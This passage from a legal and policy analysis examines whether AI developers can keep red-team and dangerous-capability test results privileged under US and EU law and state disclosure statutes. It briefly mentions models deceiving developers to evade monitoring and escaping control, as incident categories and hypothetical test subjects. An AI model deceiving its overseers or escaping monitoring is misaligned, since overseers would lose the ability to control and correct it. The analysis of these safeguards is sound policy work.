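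The firm claims only "a strong argument" for privilege, and some of its own advice would weaken that argument. The 2025 paper urges companies to build testing into product design and treat it as an indispensable part of development. It also warns against funding development from profitable departments while leaving legal and compliance departments to pay for safety. This is sensible engineering advice, but an opponent could use it to argue that the tests served a business purpose rather than a legal one. Capital One's opponents made a similar argument based on how the bank paid for Mandiant's work.

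A company may also lose protection for its unfavourable tests if it uses a favourable one in court. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit, a federal court in California ruled in December 2025 that prompts used to investigate an AI system were work product, because they revealed how lawyers had decided to question it. But because the party that ran the investigation planned to present it through witnesses, it had to hand over all the prompts and outputs that its investigators and witnesses had used after the suit began, including unsuccessful attempts. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) quotes the court's explanation: "If you're supplying the numerator, the other side is entitled to discover the denominator." Prompts drafted by lawyers stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them.

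An AI company that told a jury about its successful final test would probably face a demand for the results of earlier rounds of testing. Merely publishing the final result might not have the same effect, because the *Concord* ruling concerned evidence for trial. But Eichen and colleagues warn that courts are more likely to find a waiver when a company discloses only favourable information.

### Luminos' privilege software

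Luminos' *Legal Privilege Manager* is software for recording AI risks under the legal department's direction. Luminos advertises that customers can "assert legal privilege over all AI risk assessments and documentation". Engineers, vendors and red-teamers agree to confidentiality terms, then record risks in the software instead of discussing them by email or on Slack.

A company that asserts privilege still has to establish it. Wang assessed OpenAI's messages one by one, even in a channel set up for legal advice. A company that put all its risk documents in the tool might weaken its position because, unlike Target, it would have no separate business assessment. A judge could then reasonably conclude that the business relied on the lawyers' assessment.

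ITLawCo's *Securing AI with red teaming* also includes a step for marking findings as privileged. It advises separating legal and business roles as well, which would help a privilege claim far more than the label.

### Google's "Communicate with Care" training

Google, which develops the Gemini models, has faced several antitrust suits that revealed how its employees used privilege labels. In the case over its search business, the US Department of Justice (2022) asked a judge to punish Google for adding lawyers to business emails as a pretext. The department objected to a training programme called "Communicate with Care", which it said directed employees to copy a lawyer, add a privilege label and include a generic request for advice, which the lawyer often never answered (ABA Journal, *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*).

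The government also quoted employees' messages. The American Bar Association's *Adding an Attorney on an Email Does Not Automatically Make It Privileged* reproduces one in which a product-management director asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread" and make it privileged by asking for advice. Google (2022) replied that its training was standard in the industry and had told employees that marking a document as privileged "does not make it so". Both accounts could be accurate, since employees may hear the warning and still add lawyers to threads to make them privileged.

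At a 2022 hearing, Judge Amit Mehta called the practice "eyebrow raising" but doubted that he could punish Google for conduct that predated the lawsuit. Google's lawyers had identified 140,000 emails on which an in-house lawyer was copied and did not respond. Google quickly handed over 98,000 of them (70%) and was still withholding about 21,000. A privilege claim can be valid even if the lawyer did not reply by email, because the lawyer may have answered by phone. But that Google released so many emails so readily suggests it had claimed privilege far too often.

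Proskauer describes a ruling on 16,000 Google documents, in which the judge relied on a sample of 210 emails. Google had dropped its privilege claims over 12% of the sample after a closer review. At that rate, 1,920 of the 16,000 documents would not be privileged, so the judge ordered Google to review the rest with equal care.

Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California was harsher in a separate case that the game developer Epic Games won against Google. In his *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), he wrote that the trial had produced "troubling evidence" of improper privilege claims by employees, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Edelman, a researcher who has criticized Google since 2014, reports in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, a collection of filings, that Pichai had admitted marking emails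 as privileged only to show that they were confidential. Edelman also quotes Donato calling the practice a "frankly astonishing abuse" of the privilege label.

Google's privilege labels mostly delayed disclosure rather than preventing it. In another case, about its advertising technology, Google withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents. Edelman argues that Google has faced no real penalty for its conduct in discovery. Donato thought it fair to let the jury assume that chats Google had deleted were unfavourable to it, but that remedy addressed lost evidence rather than false labels. An AI company that labelled its test results in the same way could therefore expect criticism and extra work, but perhaps little punishment.

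### The evidence on frontier developers

There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has marked its dangerous-capability evaluations as privileged. The disputes over "Communicate with Care" concerned competition, and none of the filings described here mentions tests of Gemini. DLA Piper's *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center* lists foundation models, the general-purpose models underlying other AI products, among the systems that red-teaming can improve, but the clients it describes are companies that deploy chatbots, such as retailers. The closest known example is OpenAI's attempt to withhold staff messages about model safety, though those were conversations rather than formal evaluations.

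This absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a privilege claim usually becomes public only after an opponent demands a document and the company refuses. Developers do publish some test results, but readers cannot tell from a published summary whether lawyers hold other findings. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), criticized developers for advertising their models' safety on the basis of internal red-teaming that neither the government nor independent researchers could check. Outsiders have that problem whether or not the developer claims privilege.

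### A worked example

Suppose a company's published policy requires it to test each new model for biological dangers before release. An outside law firm hires the testers at the suggestion of the company's general counsel. The testers ask the model for help making a biological weapon in 200 separate runs, and experts judge its answer dangerous in 12 of them. The company adds safeguards and then releases the model. Someone later uses the model in an attack, and the victims sue the company.

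The table applies to cases where a US federal court uses the primary-purpose test and nobody had threatened to sue when the testers did their work.

| Record | Would privilege probably hold? | Why | What the victims could still obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs of the 200 runs | No | They contain prompts and answers, not legal advice, and the policy required the test anyway | The logs, probably under an order restricting who may read the dangerous answers |
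| Testers' report for the release decision | No | Executives needed it to decide whether to release the model | The report, except for passages that repeat a lawyer's advice |
| Lawyer's memo on liability | Yes | A lawyer wrote it in confidence to advise the company | The 12 failures, from the logs and from testimony, and a brief description of the memo in a privilege log |
| Board slides | In part | Directors were making a business decision, although some slides set out legal advice | The slides on test results and release options, and directors' testimony about what they knew |
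| Unwritten oral briefing | Only if its main purpose was legal advice | Privilege covers conversations as well as documents, but not a tester's ordinary report to executives | No document, but testimony about the model's behaviour from those who attended |

The law firm's contract with the testers does not protect the logs or the report from disclosure, because the company had already promised to run the test. The logs might be protected if the lawyers had written new prompts after a victim threatened to sue. Those prompts could be work product, as in *Concord*, until the company used the results at trial.

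Victims have the least evidence when test results were reported only in an oral briefing, because a witness may remember that the model "sometimes failed" but forget how often or on which prompts.

Victims could not easily make up for missing logs by testing the model themselves. If each run had a 6% chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who tried ten runs would have about a 54% chance of seeing none. The victims might also have access only to the released version, which includes the new safeguards. They need the logs to show what the company saw before it added those safeguards.

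An internal audit would create another record that the company would struggle to withhold. Internal auditors report directly to the board and check whether a company's controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers use internal auditors to examine dangerous-capability tests, security and release decisions. In the example, auditors might check whether executives followed the safety policy after learning of the 12 failures.

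An internal audit report on AI risk would probably be an ordinary business record, because internal audit is a standard management function in listed companies and banks, and its reports would exist whether or not anyone sued. Putting lawyers in charge of the audit might strengthen a privilege claim, but it would damage the audit's independence if the lawyers could decide what the auditors examined or what the board saw.

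### Using a test to decide on release

The more a company relies on a test to decide whether to release a model, the weaker its claim that the results are privileged, because the release decision gives the company a business reason to have them.

Developers' published safety policies are evidence of that business reason. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies. All three included evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after release, and set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. An opponent could use such a policy to show that the company would have commissioned the work anyway, as Capital One's opponents did with its existing contract with Mandiant. A statute requiring the company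 to keep or publish an assessment would give it another reason to test that doesn't depend on wanting legal advice.

The company could keep the lawyers' test out of the release decision, but then the test would do little to make the model safer. Suppose the law firm in the example commissions a second test with better prompts, and the model gives dangerous answers in 40 of 200 runs. Giving executives that figure so they can reconsider the release weakens the claim to privilege, but without it they may approve the model based on the 12 failures they know about. The lawyers could advise against release without giving the figure, and their advice would be privileged, but the engineers would not know what to fix.

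The dilemma is less severe in courts that follow *Kellogg* or *FirstEnergy*, where a company could argue that it wanted both legal advice and a safety assessment. An AI developer would find this argument harder to make than KBR or FirstEnergy did, because those companies were investigating alleged fraud or bribery, whereas a developer tests every new model.

### Findings that reach few engineers

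As with breach reports, restricting who sees a test result can make the model harder to fix. An engineer who knows only that a model failed a biological test cannot tell whether a new safeguard blocks the 12 dangerous answers or only similar ones. The engineer needs the prompts, the answers and enough detail to rerun the test.

Engineers also need the record of earlier failures when they later change the model. DLA Piper reports that its clients' engineers often thought a change had not affected a system's safeguards, but that tests showed it had. Replacing one component, such as a model that summarizes documents, could weaken filters elsewhere. If only lawyers hold the full record of earlier failures, the team making such a change may not know which prompts to try again.

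Hiring separate teams also has drawbacks. A vendor that doesn't know about the business tests may repeat them or miss a weakness the first team could have pointed out. Few people have the expertise to judge whether an AI model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, so a company may struggle to find two good teams.

Some secrecy is justified for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. For example, a company should not send instructions for making a pathogen to its whole staff. But a security rule would give access to the people who can repair the model safely, whereas Eichen and colleagues would generally limit access to people dealing with legal risks. If a company used both rules, an engineer trusted with dangerous material might still be unable to read the lawyers' findings.

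DLA Piper's method reduces this drawback because the firm reports the worst answers to developers and tests their fixes. But it also makes the findings look more like engineering advice, which counted against Clark Hill's report on its data breach. The interviews about data breaches show that lawyers sometimes sacrifice useful detail to protect privilege. There is no comparable evidence yet on how often this happens in AI testing.

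### The case for privileged testing

Companies may test more thoroughly if the results are less likely to be used against them. Red-teaming produces a long written record, and Eichen and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to create one if they see it as a liability. An opponent could use the record to argue that the company knew about a flaw and did too little to fix it. This risk is greatest for a company that tests thoroughly, finds many problems and cannot fix them all before release.

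The worked example shows how large this incentive could be. With a 6% failure rate, a company that ran the test only ten times would have a better-than-even chance of recording no dangerous answers, while one that ran it 200 times would almost certainly record some. If both companies released the same model, the more careful one would have left plaintiffs more evidence of what it knew, a disadvantage that privilege would reduce.

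Lawyers can also find problems that engineers miss. DLA Piper says its tests of a large retailer's chatbot revealed pricing errors, privacy problems and inconsistent ways for customers to report unsafe products. The firm is describing a service it sells, but people who know consumer law would plausibly notice different failures. A company that wants candid advice about those failures has a legitimate reason to keep it confidential.

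There is little direct evidence that privilege makes AI testing more thorough. An advertisement by Luminos quotes an unnamed customer who said that privilege let the company "examine our thorniest issues with full transparency", but this is weak evidence. Companies also have other reasons to test thoroughly. A court can hold a company negligent for failing to look for an obvious danger, and a developer that has publicly promised to draw out a model's full capabilities would struggle to defend a test of only ten runs.

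The argument for privilege is more convincing for the lawyer's memo than for the test logs. A lawyer who must say whether 12 failures in 200 tests make a release negligent needs to write frankly, and victims can argue their case without reading the memo. Protecting the logs as well would give the company a stronger incentive to test, but it would deny victims the best record of what the model did.

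## American disclosure laws for frontier AI

The victims in the biological-weapons example could get the company's test logs only by suing, but a legislature can require developers to disclose what they find whether or not anyone sues. California has done this since January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Both laws require summaries of risk assessments rather than the full assessments, and neither mentions legal privilege. A developer can comply with either law while keeping its most candid analysis in a lawyer's memo, though it risks a penalty if the omission makes its published summary misleading.

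### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

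The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that helps a human attacker break into hospital computers would probably fall outside this definition, because the attacker is supervising it.

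Large developers must publish two documents on their websites:

- **A safety framework.** It describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, decides whether to release a model and responds to incidents. The company must review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
- **A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model.** The company must publish it no later than the model's release. It includes summaries of the risk assessments conducted under the framework, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

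Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
- **Incidents.** Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

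California exempts these filings from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year. The exemption does not stop a plaintiff from asking for the company's copy during discovery.

The act does not count a dangerous test result as a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If testers found that an unreleased model gave dangerous biological advice, the company would not have to file an incident report. Outsiders would learn of the finding only through the summary in the transparency report.

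Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. Privilege is not on the list. A company would have a weak argument that it falls under compliance with other laws, because privilege allows a client to withhold advice but does not require the client to do so. The company would rarely need this argument, since it writes the published summary itself and can leave the advice out.

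Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and only large developers face penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and separate provisions protect employees who report dangers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments made the act similar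 to California's.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also requires a published framework and a transparency report for each model, and permits the same redactions, with the same five-year rule for redacted information. Summaries of internal-use assessments go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. New York's public records law does not cover the summaries or the incident reports.

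New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from postponing its report by asking lawyers to study whether the facts amount to an incident. GM's delay was possible because its deadline began only when the company decided that a defect affected safety. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the act does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigation ends.

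In both states, the incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The developer does not have to explain the cause, so its lawyers can direct the investigation into the cause and claim privilege over the results. But New York's act lets the state's office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

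The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but a plaintiff suing for negligence could still try to use a published report as evidence of what the developer knew.

### Colorado's lost non-waiver clause

Colorado came closer to dealing with privilege, but in a law about discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or another important opportunity. Companies using these systems had to complete impact assessments, and the attorney general could require them to hand over the full assessment within 90 days. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, a 2025 amendment that mainly delayed the law to 30 June 2026, stated that if an assessment contained privileged information, "the disclosure does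 not constitute a waiver of the privilege or protection". A parallel clause covered documents from developers.

This was a form of selective waiver. The clause left two points open:

- **Whether a company could refuse to hand over privileged passages.** The text assumed that a filing might contain them but did not expressly require it.
- **Whether other courts would honour the clause.** A federal court hearing a claim under federal law applies federal privilege rules, and might have found a waiver anyway.

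No court is likely to resolve either point, because Colorado has replaced its AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Attorney General Phillip Weiser had said he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

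The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. It also drops the non-waiver clause. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must instead give business customers a general statement of a system's known risks and harmful uses. They may protect trade secrets and "information protected from disclosure by state or federal law", which probably includes privileged material. For three years, they must also keep records that demonstrate compliance, such as version histories and update notices.

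### Keeping the damaging analysis in a lawyer's memo

| Law | Does it mention privilege? | What must the company disclose? | Could the damaging analysis stay in a lawyer's memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Summaries of assessments and their results | Yes, unless its absence makes a public statement misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Summaries of assessments and their results | Yes, with the same limit |
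| Colorado's 2024 act | Yes, disclosure to the attorney general was not a waiver | The full impact assessment, on request | Yes, if the memo was separate from the assessment |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Not by name | A general statement of known risks | Yes, but the company must still state the risks it knows about |

In the biological-weapons example, the company's own test produced 12 dangerous answers in 200 runs, and a better test commissioned by its lawyers produced 40. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the transparency report to summarize assessments conducted under the company's framework. The company could argue that the lawyers' test was not conducted under its framework and publish only the lower figure.

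The duty to report on internal use is broader because it covers "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model inside the company and does not mention the framework. If the lawyers' test had examined whether the model could escape monitoring while working for the company's own engineers, the state could reasonably demand a summary. The company could reply that both acts preserve existing rights, which might include privilege. No court appears to have decided the question.

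The ban on misleading statements limits the company more. A report that gives the lower figure is literally accurate, but it could mislead readers about the danger if the company knows of a much worse result. Both acts exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. To use this exemption, the company might have to explain what it knew, including what its lawyers' testers had found. Under Stein's reasoning in the OpenAI case, a company that relies on legal advice to prove its good faith waives privilege over that advice.

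A company can also violate either act by failing to follow its own framework, which must describe how the company reviews risk assessments before release. A promise to consider all relevant evidence would be hard to reconcile with hiding the lawyers' test result from the executives who approve the model, but a vaguer promise would be easier to keep. Either way, the attorney general would first have to learn about the second test, probably from an employee.

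Unlike Colorado's law, the California and New York acts have no clause preserving privilege over what companies disclose, so companies have a reason to file as little as possible. A company could argue that it doesn't voluntarily waive privilege by filing what the law requires, but both acts require only a summary. If it added its lawyers' analysis, it would be disclosing that analysis voluntarily and could lose privilege over it against everyone.

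### How a duty to keep records affects privilege

A legal duty to make a record undermines both work-product protection and attorney–client privilege. A company required by law to write a report would have written it even if it expected no lawsuit, which defeats a work-product claim. Attorney–client privilege does not apply either, because a report written for publication or for a regulator is not a confidential request for legal advice.

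SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly require only a few records, but a company's duty to follow its own safety framework could add others. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risks and give a written report to the executives who approve releases, it now has a legal duty to write that report, so its lawyers could hardly claim that they commissioned the work only because they expected a lawsuit.

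KBR and Experian each won court decisions that let them keep records of their investigations private, even though the law required them to investigate. A court following either decision could protect the interviews and analysis behind a required AI report, but not the report the company files.

The duty to summarize a test also does not require a developer to keep the logs. The five-year retention rule in both acts covers only information that a company redacts from a published document. A developer could therefore write the summary and delete the logs, unless its framework promised to keep them, it expected a lawsuit, or another law required it to keep them. Colorado's new three-year rule is more useful in principle, because it covers records that show compliance, but it does not require developers to keep test results.

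Disclosure laws can strengthen some privilege claims. A company should ask its lawyers whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, or whether a summary would mislead the public, because these are legal questions. The lawyers' answer is privileged, and so is an engineer's candid email asking for it. Eichen and colleagues thought privilege was harder to claim for tests with no defined regulatory context, and SB 53 provides that context. Companies will probably give plaintiffs the required report but hold more of the discussion about what to put in it with lawyers.

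### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law requires frontier developers to disclose their risk assessments. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which drew on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

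By 4 December Congress had three main proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would use independent organizations to check models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
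- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the checking here too.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

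Hashim and colleagues do not discuss privilege or access to company documents, though the bills' effect would depend heavily on both. Government evaluators could run a biological test themselves, and the result would not be a confidential communication between the company and its lawyers. But the evaluators would probably be testing the current version of the model, so they would need the earlier records to tell what the company knew before it added safeguards.

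A licensing system like MONITOR's could make privilege less useful to companies. A regulator that cannot force a company to hand over a privileged report may still be able to refuse approval until the company provides enough evidence that the model is safe. SAFE's draft liability rules could have a similar effect in lawsuits. They would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims did not have to prove carelessness, they would need documents showing what the company knew less often.

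Companies are lobbying over disclosure laws for frontier AI. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and said it could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release.

The White House relies on voluntary commitments. Its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, who mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

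The deadline could still weaken a privilege claim. A company that hires an auditor to meet it will struggle to show that it commissioned the audit only because of the threat of a lawsuit. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" and argued that audits should be mandatory and independent.

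### Four ways to write a disclosure law

Publishing summaries, as California and New York require, gives everyone some information and carries little security risk. The main objection is that the company decides what the summary contains. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a few figures, especially how many times the company ran each test. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten runs with no dangerous answers are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%, whereas 200 such runs would rule out any rate above about 1.5%. Publishing the number of runs would therefore let readers recognize a superficial test, and weaken the incentive to test less. Very detailed results could show attackers where a model is weak, so some redaction would still be necessary.

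If developers filed their full assessments confidentially, a regulator could compare them with the public summaries. The main objection is security. The files could contain working instructions for a weapon or describe flaws the developer has not yet fixed, and a state office may protect them less well than the developer does. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most dangerous material at the developer's offices.

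A regulator also needs enough expert staff to understand the filings. Colorado budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time employee to handle its new law, which does not require companies to file assessments. New York's plan to charge large developers for the cost of running its office is more promising. A confidential filing would also need a non-waiver clause, or companies would try to remove anything that might be privileged. Even then, injured people would learn nothing from the filing unless the regulator acted on it.

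Requiring a separate factual report would keep legal advice privileged. The company would record the model version, prompts, number of runs, results, safeguards and retests, and its lawyers would write a privileged memo on liability. Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a similar division for data breaches.

A company could still leave out its most important conclusion, such as an engineer's view that the safeguards will fail, by calling it analysis rather than fact. It could also avoid recording bad results by running fewer tests. The law would therefore need to set a minimum amount of testing and explicitly cover tests commissioned by lawyers. Companies would object that covering those tests exposes their lawyers' strategy. That objection is reasonable for tests designed after someone has threatened to sue, and a legislature could exempt them. It is much weaker for tests done before a release.

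Declaring listed safety records non-privileged would do the most to prevent evasion. The list might include test logs, evaluation reports and incident analyses, whoever commissioned them. Courts would probably order disclosure of most logs anyway, so the main benefit would be speed. The tobacco companies' privilege claims, for example, delayed access to the special-projects papers for nearly ten years.

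The strongest objection to a rule that exposed every report is that companies would write less. Lawyers in data-breach cases already told investigators not to produce final reports, and the rule would give them more reason to give that instruction. A state could also achieve only part of such a rule, because federal courts apply federal law to work product even in cases that otherwise depend on state law. A complete rule would have to come from Congress. Dangerous material would also reach plaintiffs' lawyers, although judges could restrict who sees it.

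A factual report of test results is the best basis for a disclosure law, because it gives outsiders the evidence they most need and still lets companies get candid legal advice. Companies could file the report confidentially and publish the number of test runs and failures. If the law made only the raw logs non-privileged, investigators could check the report without seeing the lawyers' discussion of it.

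New York may be able to try part of this without new legislation, because its office can consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could start by requiring every summary to state how many runs the developer performed and how many failed. A rule covering tests commissioned by lawyers would be more vulnerable in court, because the RAISE Act preserves existing rights and does not mention privilege.

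## European Union rules on AI documents and in-house lawyers

California and New York let developers write their own summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union's AI Act also lets a regulator demand the documents behind such a summary, and a company may find it harder to withhold them by involving in-house lawyers. American privilege covers advice from both in-house and outside lawyers, but EU competition law does not protect in-house advice. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, will probably take the same position when it supervises AI.

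### Akzo Nobel

The leading case is *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2003 Commission officials searched the premises of Akzo Nobel, a chemical company, and its subsidiary Akcros in Manchester for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied two emails between Akcros' general manager and Akzo's competition-law coordinator, a member of the Dutch bar and a permanent employee in Akzo's legal department. The companies claimed privilege and asked for the emails back.

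The Court applied two conditions from its 1982 decision in *AM & S Europe v Commission*. A communication must be connected to the client's rights of defence, and it must come from an independent lawyer, one the client does not employ. Akzo's lawyer did not meet the second condition. His contract required the company to respect his independence, and the Dutch bar supervised him, but the Court held that an employee depends economically on the employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategy. His work as competition-law coordinator tied him even more closely to the business.

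Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, gave another reason, which applies directly to safety research. In a passage quoted by New Law Journal, she warned that companies could hand evidence to their legal departments "under cover of a request for legal advice" mainly to keep it from investigators. She thought an employed lawyer would find this hard to resist. The plan by Brown & Williamson's in-house counsel to receive scientific papers from BAT illustrates her concern.

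But employment is an imperfect test of a lawyer's independence. Outside law firms helped the tobacco companies manage research, and outside lawyers discouraged written reports on data breaches. A law firm that depends on one large client may have as much reason to please it as an employee does.

Another limit on EU privilege may matter more for AI tests. White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI* explains that privilege covers a client's preparatory documents only if the client created them exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer. Discussing a document with a lawyer is not enough. A test report that a company also used to decide whether to release a model would probably not qualify, even if an outside European lawyer had requested the test. Under *Kellogg*, by contrast, legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes.

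### Criticism of the in-house rule

Many lawyers wanted the Commission to change the rule when it reviewed its competition procedures. They argued that privilege for in-house lawyers would help companies obey the law, much like the argument about candour in *Upjohn*. Commission competition staff rejected that argument in a November 2025 policy brief, calling the claimed benefits unsubstantiated, according to Hogan Lovells. The brief expresses its authors' views and does not bind the Commission.

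Critics also say that national laws have changed since *Akzo*, when the Court found no predominant trend towards protecting in-house advice. The brief counted only five member states that protect it in national competition investigations: Ireland, Belgium, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal. Jonathan Goldsmith, a council member of the Law Society of England and Wales, said around half of the states recognize the privilege. The two figures may differ because the brief covered only competition investigations. France has since adopted a law, dated 23 February 2026, that makes some in-house legal advice confidential (McDermott's *Legal professional privilege (LPP) in France and the European Union*).

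Another objection relies on *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, a 2022 judgment that based privilege partly on the right to private life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. White & Case read it as protecting legal advice generally, not just advice connected to a client's defence. Goodwin (2025) suggests that the policy brief was too quick to dismiss the judgment's relevance to in-house lawyers. The judgment weakens the first condition in *AM & S*, but it concerned outside lawyers, so it does not establish that an employee can be independent.

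### Whether the rule applies to AI supervision

No EU court appears to have decided whether the *Akzo* rule applies under the AI Act. HSF Kramer's *No change for in-house lawyers' EU legal privilege status* (2025) explains that EU legislation does not define the privilege and that courts developed it in competition cases. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers* predicts that the Commission will apply the same limits to AI and that the dispute will reach the courts. That seems likely, because the Court's reasoning about employees doesn't depend on the subject of the investigation. A company could argue in reply that *Akzo* rested partly on the Commission's special powers against cartels.

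The European Commission's procedural rules for AI cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not settle whether in-house legal advice is privileged, because they never mention legal privilege. They allow only named outside lawyers and experts to read the unredacted case file, and bar a company's own employees, including its lawyers. But this restriction protects other companies' secrets and does not determine privilege.

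A recent competition case suggests that the in-house rule can extend to advice from lawyers outside the EU. In February 2026, while investigating how the American company Broadcom licensed its VMware software, the Commission demanded documents that included advice from Broadcom's in-house lawyers in the United States. On 3 August, the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. Blake Morgan's *The importance of obtaining legal advice from external counsel* reports that, in the court's provisional view, EU law determines what a company may withhold from the Commission, even if the documents are kept abroad and American law protects them. Broadcom has appealed, and its main challenge to the demand is still pending.

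The Commission let Broadcom withhold advice from external American lawyers, but only as a courtesy to another legal system. Linklaters' *General Court Commission's document reach is global while privilege has limits* notes that EU courts have never decided whether such advice is privileged. The 1982 test refers to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, so an American developer that replaced its in-house lawyers with a New York law firm might still lack protection.

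### What developers must document

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission that they are developing one, test it adversarially, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's 2024 text presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

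A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assess the risks of biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter would therefore cover a model that helps people break into hospital computers, while SB 53 probably does not.

Companies that follow the chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each covered model, a Safety and Security Model Report. The model report includes:

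- a description of the model, its capabilities and how the company developed it
- the company's reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the methods and results of its risk assessment, with random samples of prompts and answers from the relevant tests
- any available reports from independent outside evaluators

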